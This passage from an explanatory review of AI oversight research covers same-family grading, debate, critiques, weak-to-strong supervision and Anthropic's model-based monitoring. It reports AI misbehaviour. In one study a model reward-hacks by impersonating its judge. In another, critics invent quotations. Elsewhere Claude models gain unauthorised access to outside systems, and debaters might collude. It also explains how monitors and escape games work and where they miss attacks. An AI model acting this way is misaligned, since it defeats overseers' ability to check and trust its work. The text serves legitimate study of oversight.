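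*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of same-family grading at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the model in training soon overtook it. The judge read each solution without an answer key and voted on it eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

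Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

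These errors can occur even if the judge has no preference for its own family. The experiment had no judge from another family, so it doesn't show whether being from the same family as the model it graded made the judge easier to exploit. Reward hacking happened even faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one.

### What repeated selection does

Even if a model never learns new tricks, repeated grading changes which errors remain. Suppose a developer keeps the work that a grader passes, trains the next model on it, and repeats the process. The grader passes 90% of correct work, 10% of work with flaw A and 90% of work with flaw B, a blind spot that it shares with the author model. If $c_n$, $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the shares of correct work, flaw A and flaw B after $n$ rounds, then

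$$\frac{b_n}{a_n} = 9^n\,\frac{b_0}{a_0}, \qquad \frac{b_n}{c_n} = \frac{b_0}{c_0}.$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by nine, and B never shrinks relative to correct work. Starting with 80% correct work and 10% of each flaw gives these results:

| Rounds | Correct | Flaw A | Flaw B | All work passed | Wrong work passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 1 | 87.8% | 1.2% | 11.0% | 89.0% | 82% |
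| 2 | 88.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 89.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 0.02% | 11.1% | 90.0% | 90% |

The process improves the work, mostly in the first round. Flaw B soon accounts for nearly every remaining error, though it doesn't come to dominate the work as a whole. The grader becomes much worse at catching these errors, although its behaviour on each type of work hasn't changed. A developer who measured it on a labelled sample at the start would still believe it catches half of all wrong work, when it now catches a tenth.

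The calculation assumes that each piece of work has at most one flaw, that the grader's pass rates stay fixed, and that nothing else filters the work. It also assumes that each new model exactly reproduces the mix of accepted work and that no new flaws appear. The last assumption failed in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the model developed ways to fool the judge.

Small changes in the pass rates compound over many rounds. If the grader passes 95% of work with flaw B but still 90% of correct work, the ratio of work with flaw B to correct work grows by 5.6% each round. After 20 rounds, flaw B affects about 27% of all outputs. Adding a second grader with different blind spots makes flaw B rarer. If the second grader passes 90% of correct work and 45% of work with flaw B, regardless of the first grader's verdict, the ratio halves each round. After three rounds, flaw B affects about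 1.5% of outputs.

### Critiques

A model can also help a judge by pointing out flaws. Elasky and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Saunders and colleagues with showing that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but they also wrote outputs that were harder to criticise. Critics can invent problems too, which may lead a judge to reject sound work. When a model criticises its own work, it can't report flaws it doesn't recognise, and a judge may mistake its silence for evidence that the work is sound.

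Elasky and colleagues tested critiques with recent models. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and another copy decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model from the same developer then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge received only the argument for the solution. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

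| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Change with critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains were statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and barely changed its false negative rate. False positives matter most when the verdict serves as a reward.

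Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two critic-judge pairs that showed no gain. But the pairs that gained were also the most capable, and with only five pairs, the researchers can't tell whether the gains came from these conditions or from general ability.

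The results show that a model can usefully criticise solutions by another copy of itself, but not how many errors both copies missed or whether a critic from another model family would have found more.

### Debate before a judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model judges. The hope is that the debater with the true answer can expose the flaws in the other's case. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit in Khan's study may therefore have come from giving the judge missing evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

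Some early comparisons also made debate look better by comparing it with a weak alternative. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues let their consultant defend its own solution, so their gains don't depend on this handicap. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference once the judge had read the first critique.

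The main new evidence in 2026 comes from training. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise its own solutions, giving the critic a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic also kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, which prevented the model's accuracy from declining after its peak. This is probably the more useful result for a developer who has no answer key.

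But the critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because attacking them earned more reward.

When the judge was weakened by having to answer briefly and without hidden reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, and accuracy on the problems then nearly matched the result with the standard judge and no reply, even though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stayed below the result with the answer key. One possible reason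 is that the solver and critic shared weights, so neither could point out an error that the model didn't recognise.

Some protocols have models cooperate rather than compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step to reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak judges find a consensus easier to check than a sophisticated argument. However, two models with the same misconception may reach a wrong consensus without ever disagreeing.

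### Debaters' confidence

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that debaters' confidence, which a judge might want to know, was badly inflated. They held 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately stated its chance of winning.

One side wins each debate, so calibrated debaters would give themselves a 50% chance of winning on average, however good or bad the judge. Their average was 73% after the opening speech, and hearing the opposing arguments raised it to 83% by the end of the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance at 75% or more.

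Three further sets of debates pitted each model against an identical copy of itself:

| Condition | After the first speech | After the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Also told that the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Told that the opponent was equally capable, with confidence shown to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% |

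Differences in ability can't explain the overconfidence here. Telling the models the correct probability removed it at first, but some of it returned as they argued. Making the figures public had little effect.

No judge saw these figures, but they show how little weight a judge should give to a high one. The eventual loser must have claimed 75% or more in at least 61.7% of the debates between different models. Even if every winner did so too, a debater who made this claim won at most

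$$\frac{1}{1+0.617} \approx 62\%$$

of the time. When both debaters claim 75%, the claims don't help the judge choose. A gap between the two debaters' figures could still be informative, because ranking doesn't require calibration.

The models were also estimating their chance of winning, not the chance that their side was right. If confident claims influence a judge, training debaters to win could inflate the claims further. A developer who wants to show debaters' confidence to a judge should first check it against the outcomes of earlier debates with known answers.

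### People as the final judge

Having a person make the final judgment removes some of the errors that related models share, but people make systematic errors of their own. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

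Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The paper also reports that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Claude Sonnet 4 was judging models from its own family, but two judges are too few to tell whether that made a difference.

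Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. When copies of the same model discussed a case, a lone dissenter with the right answer abandoned it more often than one with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in panels of different models. Discussion among copies can therefore remove a correct dissent that a developer would have wanted to see.

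Debaters can also exploit people's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined 196 written explanations by people who had judged a debate in which one side used a biased argument. The judges sided with the debater who used it 62% of the time, though that figure alone doesn't show how often those verdicts were wrong. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but the sample was small and some cases were easier.

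Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked people to assess an AI system's answers and then search for information online. People's confidence in the answers rose after the search, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers found no overall advantage for either of the simple oversight methods they tested, but they caution that this result is only weak evidence about more elaborate methods.

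Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people seemed to benefit from a model's help. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If people know a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $a$ of the others, the combined accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)\,a.$$

Suppose a person can answer a fraction $k = 0.4$ of the questions unaided and accepts the model's answers on the rest, where the model's accuracy is $a = 0.7$. Together they are 82% accurate. If the model is 70% accurate on all the questions, the pair looks better than the model alone, but the person has caught none of its errors on the questions that needed oversight. As the questions get harder and $k$ approaches zero, the pair's advantage disappears. Experiments on oversight should therefore report results separately for the questions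 that the person couldn't answer unaided.

### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

A weaker model can also supply training labels for a stronger one, which is called weak-to-strong supervision. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and found that such labels could bring out abilities the weaker model lacked. The stronger model may be able to ignore random mistakes in the labels, but it can learn systematic ones as though they were part of the task. Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model also gains less from a supervisor whose mistakes resemble its own.

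Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the difference in ability affects oversight. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

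Each model had separate ratings as guard and as opponent, and the researchers compared these with its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. There were four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In debate, a judge decides which side is right. In the third, the guard looks for backdoors in code, and in the fourth, it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

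More capable judges did better in debate, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. In the backdoor game, capability helped the opponent more than the guard. More capable opponents were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

The paper also considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For a total difference of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. A judge guessing between two debaters would be right half the time in a single step, so debate's higher rate may come partly from the format.

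Smaller steps help only if oversight already favours the guard. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to both the guard's and the opponent's ratings, and the guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. If the guard oversees a model 400 points more capable than itself in one step, it has a 50% chance of success. If the gap is split into two equal steps, the chance is 76% for each step and 58% for both. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 52% because there are more opportunities to fail. Without the initial advantage, the overall chance is 9% with one step and 6% with two.

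This model of oversight doesn't account for inherited blind spots. If every overseer in the chain misses the same flaw, a model with that flaw can pass every step, even if the guards' average win rates are high. Engels and colleagues also assume that debaters oppose each other, but acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### What developers do and what reviewers have found

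Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes how the company uses Claude models to check other Claude models. Anthropic judges it unlikely that a grader would collude with another model by deliberately hiding evidence of that model's misconduct.

The most direct evidence for this is human review. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the monitoring of training and the scoring of simulated sessions. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts without using the models' scores, and didn't find many important misses. But Anthropic gives no miss rate. Reading 300 random transcripts without finding a miss would only establish with 95% confidence that misses occur in fewer than about 1% of transcripts. The researchers also read only a handful of transcripts from one of the sabotage tests.

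Anthropic also tested directly for self-preference. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively none, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount on ambiguous judgments of quality. But Anthropic told the graders that the work was their own, which it notes doesn't happen in real use. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, such labels had little effect on ratings of code, while placing the work in the assistant's turn had a much larger effect. Anthropic's test also doesn't measure how often a grader misses an error because it would have made the same one.

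In another small test, a Claude model acting as a monitor had the chance to overlook misconduct by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw no concerning behaviour, but Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the scoring, so the test of Claude's grading also depended on a Claude grader.

Anthropic also monitors its employees' use of Claude Code. At the time of the February report, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 10,000 cases a week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test, Opus caught 91% of 187 staged attacks, all 37 in a simpler set, 98% of another 46, and all five in edited versions of real sessions. Anthropic didn't test the Sonnet filter. If the filter wrongly removed a tenth of the attacks Opus caught, the detection rate on the 187 attacks would drop from 91% to 82%.

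The staged attacks may also be easier to catch than subtle sabotage by a current model. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude Opus 4.6 to look good to these monitors, though some of the model's training rewards came from model judges with other prompts. If the model learned to exploit weaknesses in those judges, it could exploit the same weaknesses in related monitors.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why the company relies on models to review transcripts. After Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. People spending five minutes on each would have needed about 770,000 hours, or more than 380 working years.

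The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This shows that the process could recognise incidents of a known kind, but four cases are too few to estimate how many it would miss. An earlier search missed one of the four because it did not collect the relevant transcripts, so even a perfect grader would not have caught it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the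 company had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not measure the graders' errors, which would require access to the models' outputs and to independent labels. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process.

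### The case for and against same-model grading

The best argument for having a model grade itself or a closely related model is that a developer's newest model may be the only one able to follow the work. A weaker outside model would miss errors that it could catch. The developer's model is also already available, and having it review work in the same conversation is cheap, though a fresh context is safer. Finally, it can read sensitive material that the developer may not want to send to a competitor, such as internal code and the records of unreleased models, and researchers can inspect its internal states as it grades.

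The main argument against having a model grade its own outputs is that the model is least likely to notice the errors that most need an outside check. Favouritism towards its own outputs makes the problem worse in some settings, and deliberate collusion would too if it occurred.

A second grader's value depends on which errors it catches, as well as on how many. Suppose a model misses 20% of its own errors. A closely related grader also misses 20% overall, but it misses 80% of the errors that the model missed, so together they let through 16%. An unrelated grader is weaker on its own and misses 40%, but its misses are independent of the model's, so together they let through only 8%.
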